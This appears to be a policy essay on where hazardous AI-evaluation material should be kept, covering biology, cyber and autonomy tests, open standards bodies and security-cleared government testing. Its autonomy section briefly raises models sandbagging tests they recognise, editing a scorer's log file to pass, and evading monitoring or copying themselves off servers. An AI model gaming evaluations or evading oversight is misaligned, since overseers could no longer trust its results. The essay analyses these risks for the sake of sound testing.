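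Premise 1 is therefore true in biology, but only for a small part of each test. The hazardous parts are questions like those Li and colleagues removed, some answer keys, detailed threat scenarios and the strongest elicitation methods. Stand-in tasks, study designs and scores are mostly not hazardous. In the laboratory trial, novices with plenty of written help still mostly failed at the bench, so a leaked answer key would probably do more for someone with laboratory training, who can recognise bad advice. There are far fewer such people than amateur hackers, but one epidemic could do far more harm than one break-in, and a software update can't make leaked biological information useless. Much of this knowledge also first appeared in open journals, whereas governments classify nuclear weapons data from the start.

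### Cyber

A lot of cyber test material is already public. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of tests for AI hacking agents, includes ten practice environments and lists each one's difficulty, required techniques and public source. The techniques listed for colddbox, an easy machine, include guessing a WordPress password and then gaining higher privileges. Hobbyists train on machines like this, often with published walkthroughs, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from the list.

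In cyber tests, the hazard comes from flaws in systems that people use. Security researchers have long handled such flaws through a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maker. If the maker does not answer, or if the flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator such as a national computer emergency team can step in. The maker reproduces the flaw and writes a fix, and both sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the first report. On that date the maker releases the update and the finder publishes a description, usually with a catalogue number that lets other organisations check whether they have the problem. The finder may withhold working attack code for a few more weeks. If the maker misses the deadline, many finders publish anyway, which gives companies a reason to hurry.

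Publication does not end the danger at once, and may briefly increase it. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed, so the repair itself can lead them to the flaw while many owners have yet to install it. Suppose that each month owners update half of the machines that are still vulnerable. After six months

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

of them remain, or about 1.6 per cent. In practice the decline has a longer tail, because some equipment, such as the controllers in a factory, may run for years without updates. An answer key that depends on an ordinary software flaw is therefore severe for a few months and then fades. A tester can say in advance what will end the secrecy, which is much harder for a question about a pathogen.

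Disclosure works only if repairs keep up with discoveries, and AI models may now find flaws faster than makers can repair them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing over $100 million to secure critical software. The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had the same ability, as coordinated disclosure does for a single flaw. Epoch AI also reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, the ability was becoming common, and keeping one model's score secret would have protected little.

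Britain's AISI has shown that a government can publish detailed results from a demanding cyber test without giving solutions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the model performed on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also published how many steps each model completed for a given amount of computation, up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes).

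AISI also described the limits of its test. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It gave the ordinary advice to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. An attacker may have found the post encouraging, particularly the finding that the model kept making more progress with more computation. That is a small idea hazard, but defenders needed the same information to decide how urgently to act.

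ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that, in a follow-up about a month later, a newer version of the model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, anyone can check how easily chance could explain the improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about one time in five. The rise on the first range alone is therefore weak evidence of progress, although no earlier model had finished the second range.

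The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also describes AISI's test environment as saturated, meaning it can no longer tell the strongest models apart. AISI had already planned harder ranges with active monitoring and defence. When it retires the old ranges, it could publish their solutions, provided it withholds the tools and instructions that helped the models solve them.

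Those tools and instructions are the cyber material most likely to stay dangerous. A repaired flaw is useless to an attacker, but instructions that raise a model's score from three networks to twelve may work just as well on the next real target. They lose their value only when newer models no longer need them. Premise 1 is therefore true in cyber for unrepaired flaws, close copies of real systems and the best elicitation methods. The hazard from most flaws is temporary, but it can last for years in equipment that nobody updates, so a tester who copies a power station's controllers should treat the copy more like a biology answer key.

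### Autonomy

Autonomy tests measure whether a model can work for a long time without help, obtain money or computing power, copy itself to another machine and carry on when something goes wrong. AISI says it is interested in whether systems can carry out sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, from the group that became the testing organisation METR, published twelve tasks of this kind in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Their agents completed only the easiest. METR has since summarised progress as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

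An autonomy test contains little, if anything, that would help an attacker. In a made-up example, a model has to rent a server with a small budget, install a program there, keep it running for a day and restart it after a crash. Thousands of system administrators do this for a living, and any competent criminal group already can, so in the earlier formula p₁ is almost equal to p₀. The worry in these tests is what the model might do by itself. A person who wants to run an AI model on a rented server can rent one without the model's help.

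Testers still have good reasons to withhold the tasks. One is contamination, which can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI warns that elicitation can overstate an ability when testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so it keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. Published tasks cause the same problem on a larger scale. Even in a study with human participants, by Zhang and colleagues, a few people found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the benchmarks.

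Long tasks are also expensive to replace. Suppose a tester wants ten tasks that each take a skilled person 20 hours, and has three people try each one to get a reliable estimate of the time. This takes 600 hours of skilled work before any model attempts the tasks. If the tasks then turn up in a model's training data, most of the money spent on them is wasted.

The other reason is that gaming the test can make a model look safer than it is. AISI raises the concern that someone might manipulate an AI system to fail specific evaluation tasks. A developer could do this to avoid a damaging finding. A model might also learn to recognise a test and do badly on it without anyone intending this. Both are easier when the tasks are public. Public scoring code could also let a model pass without doing the task. If the scorer checks a log file to see whether a server stayed up for a day, a model that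 has seen the code could edit the log and let the server crash.

Security clearances do little to prevent these leaks, because the most direct one is through the developer. A tester who sends a task to a model on a company's servers is in effect sending it to the company. AISI therefore mentions guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it wants to give them enough information to trust the results without revealing its full method. These arrangements keep the test material out of training data.

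Autonomy tests do carry a few information hazards. A realistic test of whether a model could copy itself off its developer's servers, or avoid a company's monitoring, might have to imitate the actual defences, and those details would help a thief. Both are cyber hazards, which the developer can often reduce by changing its defences. Software that keeps an agent working for days could also make a better hacking agent. But AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, includes tools for building agents, so at least the basic machinery is already public. Apart from these cases, premise 1 is close to false for autonomy tests. The strong case for keeping them confidential rests instead on protecting the validity of the scores.

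### Why these ratings might be too low

Someone who favours closed venues could accept each rating and still object that attackers do not work one field at a time. Lewis and colleagues' point about missing pieces is relevant here, since a piece of information becomes more dangerous as the other pieces become easier to get. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, all of which have to succeed, and a leaked document raises the chance of the hardest step from 10 to 50 per cent. If the other four steps each have a 30 per cent chance, the document raises the chance that the whole project succeeds by

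0.4 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

If AI help lifts those four steps to 90 per cent each, the same document adds

0.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 26 per cent,

which is 81 times as much. The percentages are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the effect is real and could be large. A biology document that seemed safe to publish in 2024 might not be safe now that models can handle more of the surrounding work.

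The fields already overlap. "The Last Ones" tests hacking, but it also tests whether a model can complete 32 steps without human help. This overlap is a good reason to review old ratings regularly and to be especially careful with whichever step remains hardest. It is a weaker reason to hold autonomy tests in closed venues, because combining abilities makes a document more dangerous only if the document contains scarce information, and instructions for renting a server are easy to find.

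The other objection is that a harmless-looking task list can be an attention hazard, because it shows an attacker which steps are hard. Li and colleagues left some areas of biology off their public list for this reason, and they added no new material on how someone might release a pandemic pathogen.

Zhang and colleagues gave both groups of novices, with and without AI, the published paper that documents the method for one long virology task. The group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with AI scored 53 per cent, so AI gave no visible help. The researchers suspect that finding the right paper was a large part of the task. If so, a reference alone could be valuable to a novice, even if the paper has been public for years. The evidence is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants and some models refused to help, but it fits Bostrom's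 idea of an attention hazard well.

The laboratory trial may also have revealed new information about how difficult the work is. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of novices without AI and 27 per cent with it would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were about half the first figure and a fifth of the second. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, while growing cells proved easier. An attacker could therefore learn from the paper what the specialists had got wrong.

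This does not mean that Hong and colleagues should have kept the results secret. Knowing that most beginners fail at a step does not teach anyone to do it, and a high failure rate may discourage some people from trying. People who design safeguards also learn which steps are worth guarding. Hong and colleagues reduced the remaining risk by making the tasks biologically unrelated, so that the cells, DNA and virus in the exercises did not add up to one dangerous recipe. This made the trial less realistic. Because participants never joined the steps into a single project, the trial cannot show whether a novice could carry out the whole process.

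## Whether open standards bodies would have to publish hazardous methods

Only a small part of most evaluations is hazardous, mainly copies of real systems, some answer keys and the strongest elicitation methods. According to premise 2, an open consensus body could not write a standard without publishing that part. This could be true either because the body's rules require it to publish such details or because a standard without them would be too vague to be useful. The first reason is weaker.

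### Who reads a draft

ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, was expected to draw more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, to its April 2026 meeting in Singapore (INDiplomacy, 2026).

The committee's members first vote on a proposal. If they accept it, a working group of experts from the national bodies writes a draft. Standards Norway (2024) describes the later stages. In the optional committee stage, members of the parent committee comment or vote on the draft, and the group may send out several versions before everyone agrees on the technical content. In the enquiry stage, all ISO members receive the draft and have 12 weeks to vote, and many national bodies also ask the public for comments. Once the members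 approve the text, ISO publishes and sells it.

The AI testing documents discussed below are technical specifications, which a committee can approve without the 12-week vote of all members. Outsiders can often read these before publication too. For example, ANSI's online shop sells a draft ISO/IEC (2026) text on verifying and validating AI systems, at a price that deters some casual readers but not spies.

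This openness is partly deliberate. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents the procedural rules as a safeguard for the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, which include transparency and openness. In practice, interested people in any member country should be able to find out what a committee is working on and read the result. A secret annex to an ISO standard would fit badly with that. But the principles do not specify what a standard must contain, so a committee can leave a dangerous method out.

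At NIST, staff write a draft, post it online, invite comments and revise it as they see fit, without a vote. NIST published AI 800-2, its draft on benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026 and accepted emailed comments from anyone until 31 March. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said that it did not plan to publish the comments but might have to disclose them. For another testing draft that August, NIST (2026) asked people to leave out proprietary information because freedom-of-information law covers every comment. A virologist therefore can't safely send NIST a hazardous example this way. But public comment does include people who would probably never get a security clearance. Civil rights groups commented on AI 800-2 in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and researchers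 did so in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

NIST alone decides what goes into its guidance, so premise 2, read as a claim about rules, is false for NIST. It is more plausible for ISO and IEC, where members may refuse to approve what they cannot read. Two older standards show what happened when people kept part of the material secret.

### Attacks on smartcards

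The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, are rules for evaluating the security of computer products. Smartcards, such as bank cards, are among the products that laboratories test most aggressively. A laboratory tries to break the chip, and a certification body reviews its work. Lomne (2016) explains in *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* that a general evaluation method covers all products, and extra documents adapt it to smartcards.

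The public supplementary document is the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a method for rating how hard an attack is. A 2012 talk at CARDIS, a smartcard research conference, lists the factors as time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples, equipment and access to "open" samples (roughly, chips whose contents or protections the tester controls). The laboratory scores these separately for "identification" (working out the attack for the first time) and "exploitation" (repeating it on another card).

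If an attack scores 22 points for identification and 9 for exploitation, its total is 31. The next attacker needs only the effort covered by the 9 exploitation points if someone publishes a full recipe. The scoring method therefore also roughly indicates how much harm a leaked recipe would do. An AI elicitation method can be an extreme case, since a skilled team may need weeks to find one that a stranger could copy in five minutes.

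The laboratories share a catalogue of attack methods through a restricted group, the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), and do not publish the detailed instructions. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, its members come from certification bodies, laboratories, chip developers and end users. The group publishes the rating method and examples of how to apply it. Schröder, in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, explains that the examples use theoretical designs with publicly known countermeasures, so readers can follow the general steps without learning about any manufacturer's chip. A laboratory can't pass or fail a product from the examples alone and has to demonstrate the attack on the product itself.

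The arrangement is still in use. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards group for secure chips, describes the JHAS method as the way to rate attacks under the European Union's certification scheme. ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, updated its page on the document in December 2025.

This is fairly strong evidence against premise 2. An ISO standard has supported serious attack testing for years without containing the attacks. Nobody had to persuade ISO to accept a secret annex, because a separate group of specialists maintains the sensitive catalogue. That group includes competing private companies, so its members evidently found a way to share dangerous information outside a classified programme.

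The case is less encouraging for outsiders who want to check the tests, because they can't tell whether the catalogue lacks an important attack or whether one laboratory tries harder than another. Chip makers would also rather not publicize weaknesses in their products, and the group's director works for one, STMicroelectronics. A leak might also matter less than it would in AI, since a thief with instructions for a physical attack still needs the card and perhaps an expensive laboratory.

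Not all chip testers keep their attack methods secret. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) covers another certification scheme, and its licence lets anyone redistribute it without restriction. The two schemes cover different products, so this doesn't show that the smartcard group is too cautious. But the specialists clearly decide how much to publish, and writing a standard doesn't determine that decision.

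### Secret ciphers in police radios

TETRA is a radio standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, used by police forces, emergency services and infrastructure companies. The standard was public, but from the 1990s ETSI kept the encryption algorithms secret and gave them to manufacturers under conditions. ETSI published the conditions themselves, in documents such as *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2012). Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023) describes how manufacturers had to keep the algorithms in protected hardware or in software that resisted extraction.

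Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted the algorithms from an ordinary Motorola radio anyway. In 2023 they published several serious weaknesses, the worst of them in an algorithm called TEA1. Its key appears to have 80 bits, but the algorithm reduces it to 32. An attacker who tries every key therefore needs at most

2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

attempts, which is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, times fewer than for a real 80-bit key. An ordinary computer can do that quickly. The journalist Zetter, in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*, reports that infrastructure operators around the world use TEA1, as do some police and military agencies outside Europe.

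In July, ETSI (2023) replied that export regulations governed the strength of the encryption and that it did not consider the weakness a "backdoor". It added that the researchers had found no weakness in TEA2 and TEA3, the versions for police and similar users inside and outside Europe. In October the responsible committee agreed unanimously to publish all the algorithms, and in November ETSI (2023) said it was open to independent academic reviews. A fuller version of the announcement in Critical Communications Review (2023) adds that secret algorithms were common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a system is widely used.

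TETRA is an even more direct counterexample to premise 2 than smartcards are, because a consensus body kept part of its own standard secret for decades and the industry accepted the arrangement. It also shows how badly restricted annexes can work. Many of TEA1's customers presumably had no idea how little protection they were getting. Midnight Blue thought that top-tier adversaries, the people it was most important to keep out, probably already had the specifications through theft or through manufacturers in their own countries. The researchers had some interest in making secrecy look futile, but their guess is plausible because so many manufacturers held the algorithms.

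The comparison with AI tests has a limit, though. ETSI's *TCCE Activity Report 2023* explains that a good cipher's strength lies in the length and randomness of its key, so it stays safe when everyone knows how it works. A working attack on a water company, by contrast, is dangerous once published. TETRA therefore gives little reason to publish hazardous answer keys, but good reason to publish enough about a test's design for outsiders to find its faults. If a government announces that a model is "below" a threshold after a weak attempt at elicitation, the public, much like TEA1's customers, is relying on an assurance it can't check.

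### What current AI guidance contains

The American government's most detailed public text on these tests is AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (later CAISI). It is voluntary guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models. The second draft, from January 2025, has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking, where one would expect to find hazardous methods. The draft treats the eight parts of an evaluation as follows.

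| Part | What the draft contains | What it advises developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Outlines of typical attackers and attacks | Publish the general framework, consider a limited group for details |
| List of abilities tested | Seven categories for chemistry and biology, with short examples | List the tasks for each threat |
| Tasks | Types of task and a few one-line illustrations | Keep a representative sample |
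| Answer keys | None | Describe the rubric that experts used |
| Elicitation method | General techniques and kinds of tool | Record prompts and settings, specify the tools |
| Scores | None | Publish as much as public safety allows |
| Thresholds | None | Decide according to their own risk tolerance |
| Known safeguard failures | General remarks, such as that rewording a request often defeats a refusal | Publish a policy for reporting flaws |

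The hacking appendix gives a fair idea of the level of detail. Like Britain's AISI, the institute recommends separate tasks for tuning and for scoring, and it wants testers to give the model the debuggers and other software that a human expert would use. It also gives a simple way to estimate harm. If a model automates a task that takes 20 per cent of an attacker's time, the attacker can make

1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

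times as many attempts, so the harm from that kind of attack might rise by about a quarter. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this neat. A criminal would learn very little from any of this.

The institute recommends that developers describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it", and its examples include the prompts. This doesn't support premise 2, because developers may keep these records private, although publishing all of them for a dangerous hacking test would reveal the elicitation method. The institute suggests that developers might share sensitive records only with national security authorities, and its advice on public reports doesn't extend to disclosures that would endanger public safety. The chemical and biological appendix lists information that may be more suitable for a limited group, including specific steps in an attack, new routes to harm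 and information about particular pathogens. The institute also expects government agencies to study sensitive risks in classified settings, alongside its public guidance.

Public comments can push such a document towards more detail. NIST received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft and greatly expanded the second. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) then asked for more detail in the chemical and biological appendix. Requests like this can each be reasonable, but agreeing to many of them could produce a hazardous list that nobody planned. NIST can refuse them, so this pressure is more a reason for a careful final review than for a closed process.

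AI 800-2 is further from the hazard because it covers only automated benchmarks. Its three parts deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, also leaves out tests of safeguards and AI agents. It does so partly because agent tests raise extra problems of method, so the omission is not evidence that the institutes feared a leak. NIST can also explain its methods with harmless material. For AI 800-3, a paper on statistics, it used the results of 22 models on three general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and the same calculations would work on a secret biology test. NIST can also keep test data from developers when it needs to, as in the image-analysis programme that *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi,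 2026) describes.

The ISO and IEC work is more general still. ISO/IEC (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI. A planned specification on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, is more relevant here. ISO/IEC describes it as technology-agnostic guidance on terminology, on identifying risks and "attack vectors", and on planning and running an exercise. A list of attack vectors could be an attention hazard if it included something new, but a general one would mostly repeat tricks that users already share online. BSI's public page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* gives the scope of another specification, on assessing text-generating systems, which covers definitions, red-teaming methods, the interpretation of results and documentation.

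A committee that needs an example of a real test can cite one that someone else maintains. The committee then doesn't have to print the questions, and the test's owner can change or withhold them without another vote by 35 countries. MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, reports that two of the ISO/IEC testing standards cite its benchmarks as examples.

### Could a useful standard leave the details out?

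A defender of premise 2 can accept everything so far and still object that these documents avoid the hazard by leaving out the details that make a test repeatable. If a standard just requires testers to "make a serious effort", a company can test its model only through a chat window, where the model in the library test solved three networks instead of twelve, and claim that it complied. For two laboratories to get the same result, the committee would have to specify the tools and instructions, which are the dangerous part of a hacking test. The smartcard group can describe the general steps of an attack without enabling it, because the attacker still needs equipment and skill, but with an AI model the right instructions may be nearly all the attacker needs.

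Once such details are in a draft, the committee has no good way to contain them. It does not vet the experts whom national bodies send, and it can't exclude a country because another country distrusts it. Suppose each of 250 readers has a 1 per cent chance of passing a draft to someone who should not have it. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent,

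compared with 18 per cent for a group of 20. Leaving the details out of the draft but asking members to trust them might not work either. ISO members rejected SIMON and SPECK, two ciphers from the US National Security Agency, partly because they thought the agency had explained too little about the design.

This is a good argument against putting hazardous methods in a committee draft. It shows that a committee would have to publish them only if there were no other way to make testers try hard enough, and specifying evidence of effort seems to be another way. The laboratory would report the kinds of tools it used, the number of attempts, the hours its staff spent on elicitation, and the model's score with and without each improvement. AI 800-1 already recommends reporting such score comparisons.

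The committee could also test the laboratories. Suppose it publishes twenty harmless practice networks and names a widely available model with which competent testers have broken into twelve of them. A laboratory's result on a secret test would count only if the laboratory had first broken into at least eleven of the public networks with the same model. A laboratory that relied on the chat window would break into only three and fail. Laboratories could use any method, and nobody would have to publish the instructions that work on real targets. Laboratories in other fields do something similar when they measure identical samples and compare their results.

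This check is imperfect because a laboratory could tune its method to the public networks and do badly on unfamiliar ones, so the committee would have to replace the public networks from time to time. The check is harder to apply in biology, where a harmless stand-in may leave out the most important step and a laboratory that does well on the stand-in could still miss a dangerous ability. Some of the guidance needed for such tests may be too hazardous to publish.

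Standards bodies also have a practical reason to leave out exact instructions. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and the best prompts for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Any prompts in a standard would probably be out of date by publication but still partly useful to attackers with older models.

Premise 2 is therefore mostly false. Open bodies can write useful standards for these tests without publishing the dangerous parts, and have done so in a neighbouring field. A defender of closed venues can still claim that some people need to exchange the strongest elicitation methods and the most sensitive biological tasks, and that they should do so outside an ISO committee. The smartcard laboratories solved the same problem with a small private group, but they didn't face the risk that their whole catalogue of methods might fit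 into a single prompt.

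## What a security-cleared venue can do, and how well it contains information

A government can offer a stricter venue than the smartcard laboratories' private group, with vetted staff, guarded rooms and networks that aren't connected to the internet. According to premise 3, hazardous information that enters such a venue would stay there. The venue also has to be able to test models well, because there is little point in keeping a poor test secret.

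### The American testing programme

In the United States, the closed venue is mainly a network of agencies. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to work together to write tests, assess risks and red-team models on subjects from nuclear weapons to critical infrastructure. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

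The taskforce combines skills that few organisations have on their own. A weapons laboratory employs people who know which step of a dangerous project is hard, but it may have nobody who can spend weeks working out the most a language model can do. An AI company usually has people who can do that, but nobody who knows which step is hard.

CAISI gets the models through agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fortune (2026) notes that the Biden administration had already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so five leading developers were then taking part. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, developers also waive their terms of service so that CAISI's testers can look for ways around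 a model's safeguards, which an outside researcher might lose an account for trying.

NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place in classified environments, and its slides show that part of CAISI's work covers ordinary abilities such as mathematics and software engineering. The May agreements "support" testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* makes the stronger claim that the models will be tested there.

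A classified environment keeps test questions from leaking to the developer, a problem that ordinary confidentiality handles badly. If the developer installs a copy of the model on a classified network, the questions stay with the government. This would be valuable for a task that reproduces an unrepaired flaw in a power station or could expose an informant. But the government then has to guard a copy of the model, possibly an unreleased one with its safeguards removed.

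### Nuclear weapons

The case for a cleared venue is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the facts a tester needs are classified. A company that writes its own questions about weapon design can't judge whether the model's answers are right, and the people who can are not allowed to share that judgment with anyone without a clearance.

In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether its experts could get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

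In August 2025 Anthropic described the results of a year of this work. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

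Checking the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran the classifier on them and sent the results back. The NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had labelled each prompt correctly, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

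In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If f is the share of prompts about weapons, then

1 − 0.052 × f = 0.962,

which gives f ≈ 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, so only about 80 or so were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent.

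That matters because real conversations about building a bomb are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people ask Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them intend harm. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would flag nine or ten of those ten, along with about a hundred harmless users. Anthropic found false alarms in real traffic when news from the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had not been told it was running. Anthropic considers the classifier effective but published no error rates for real use.

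An open committee could not have done this work, but the part that protects the public could be used outside the secure venue. Someone with a clearance turned secret knowledge into a list that people without clearances could use, and Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The nuclear case therefore supports the weak version of the argument, in which some contents stay secret, better than the strong version.

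This approach may not transfer well to other fields either. A cleared nuclear expert knows a lot that isn't public, while a cleared virologist mostly knows what other virologists know.

### Which tests need a government author

A memo by Thurnherr and colleagues (2025) sets out a more general way to decide when government should write a test, based on eight criteria. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and who has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily someone else could check that the test works.

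They apply these in two steps, first ruling out anyone who could not develop the test at all, then asking which of the remaining candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, as a company testing its own product does, they ask whether a public body would notice a bad test.

Government development of evaluations suits work that needs secrecy, classified data and independence from companies, but it is expensive and does nothing to build up a supply of outside testers. An intermediate option is for the government to contract private specialists to work with its team, where they can still be given access to classified information.

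| Evaluation | Information needed | Access to the model | Suggested developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons? | Classified, or possibly so | Extensive | Government, in-house |
| Can it help with such weapons using unclassified information? (a study with human participants) | Not very sensitive | None beyond the public's | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps companies |
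| Can it help with hacking? (tested through ordinary use) | Moderately sensitive | None beyond the public's | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps companies |

Only the first example goes to the government. The second is also about biological weapons, so the subject of a test doesn't determine who should write it. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for clearances, because much biology testing measures skills such as troubleshooting ordinary laboratory methods. The Virology Capabilities Test and the laboratory trial support this, since their designers did not need state secrets.

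The memo's conclusion about hacking may be out of date. It came out before models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and a test today might need more than ordinary access or include unpatched flaws. Thurnherr and colleagues expect the answers to change, and say that several of the criteria depend on questions that researchers have barely studied. The criteria are more durable than the examples, but one criterion, urgency, is a problem for cleared venues.

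### Who can get into the room

A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to a report on recruiting AI specialists for emergencies by LawAI, a legal research institute. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. Even the government's faster hiring routes often take three to six months. Britain's AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its first test, so a specialist who applied for a clearance on the day of the first test could easily have missed several versions of the model while waiting.

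The required security clearances are usually open only to American citizens, which excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in the United States. LawAI adds that rules on past drug use may deter other candidates, and that people who own shares in AI companies face conflict-of-interest rules. Most of the relevant expertise is outside government, according to LawAI's interviews, and the federal teams that have some are small and overstretched.

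Requiring clearance may exclude the person who knows how to raise a model's score from three networks to twelve. A cleared team that is weak at elicitation will produce false negatives, and secrecy will make them harder to notice. This problem is less serious for routine testing than for emergencies, because an agency can start clearing people years ahead. LawAI recommends a reserve corps of specialists cleared in advance, and contractors and national laboratories already employ cleared scientists.

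Funding is harder to find. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year. That is about one eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads (an invented but not extravagant figure), the budget would pay for 25 people. They would have to cover five or more developers and three or four kinds of risk, and also write guidance.

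The centre has also had trouble keeping people. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job in addition to his own. The TRAINS taskforce makes up for some of this, since other agencies pay their own experts, but it depends on the centre for coordination. Security work, such as managing access controls, also takes staff time away from testing.

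### One store and many readers

In its slides, CAISI calls itself a "central hub" for testing across the government. Under agreements with CAISI, developers give it privileged access to models before release, and the two sides share results confidentially. Organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, give it access to private benchmarks. It has also built an automated system that searches for attacks on leading models. If CAISI did not hold all of this, a foreign intelligence service would have to break into several companies and research groups to get it.

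The hub also adds a copy of much of this material without removing the original. Suppose a developer has a 4 per cent chance each year of losing a hazardous file to a thief, and that the government, which guards things better, has a 2 per cent chance of losing its own copy. The chance that someone steals the file from one place or the other is

1 − 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 5.9 per cent.

Sharing the file with a venue twice as safe as the company raises the risk by almost half. The calculation leaves out the extra effort spies would put into attacking a venue that holds so much, and the extra value of files that complete one another. It also leaves out the benefits of sharing. A government that finds a flaw early may get it repaired, and it may help a careless developer protect its own copy. A cleared venue is clearly the right place for material that only the government holds, such as nuclear data,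 because there is no second copy to protect.

The number of readers matters as much as the number of copies. If clearances made each of the 250 readers in the earlier committee example ten times as reliable, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 92 per cent to

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

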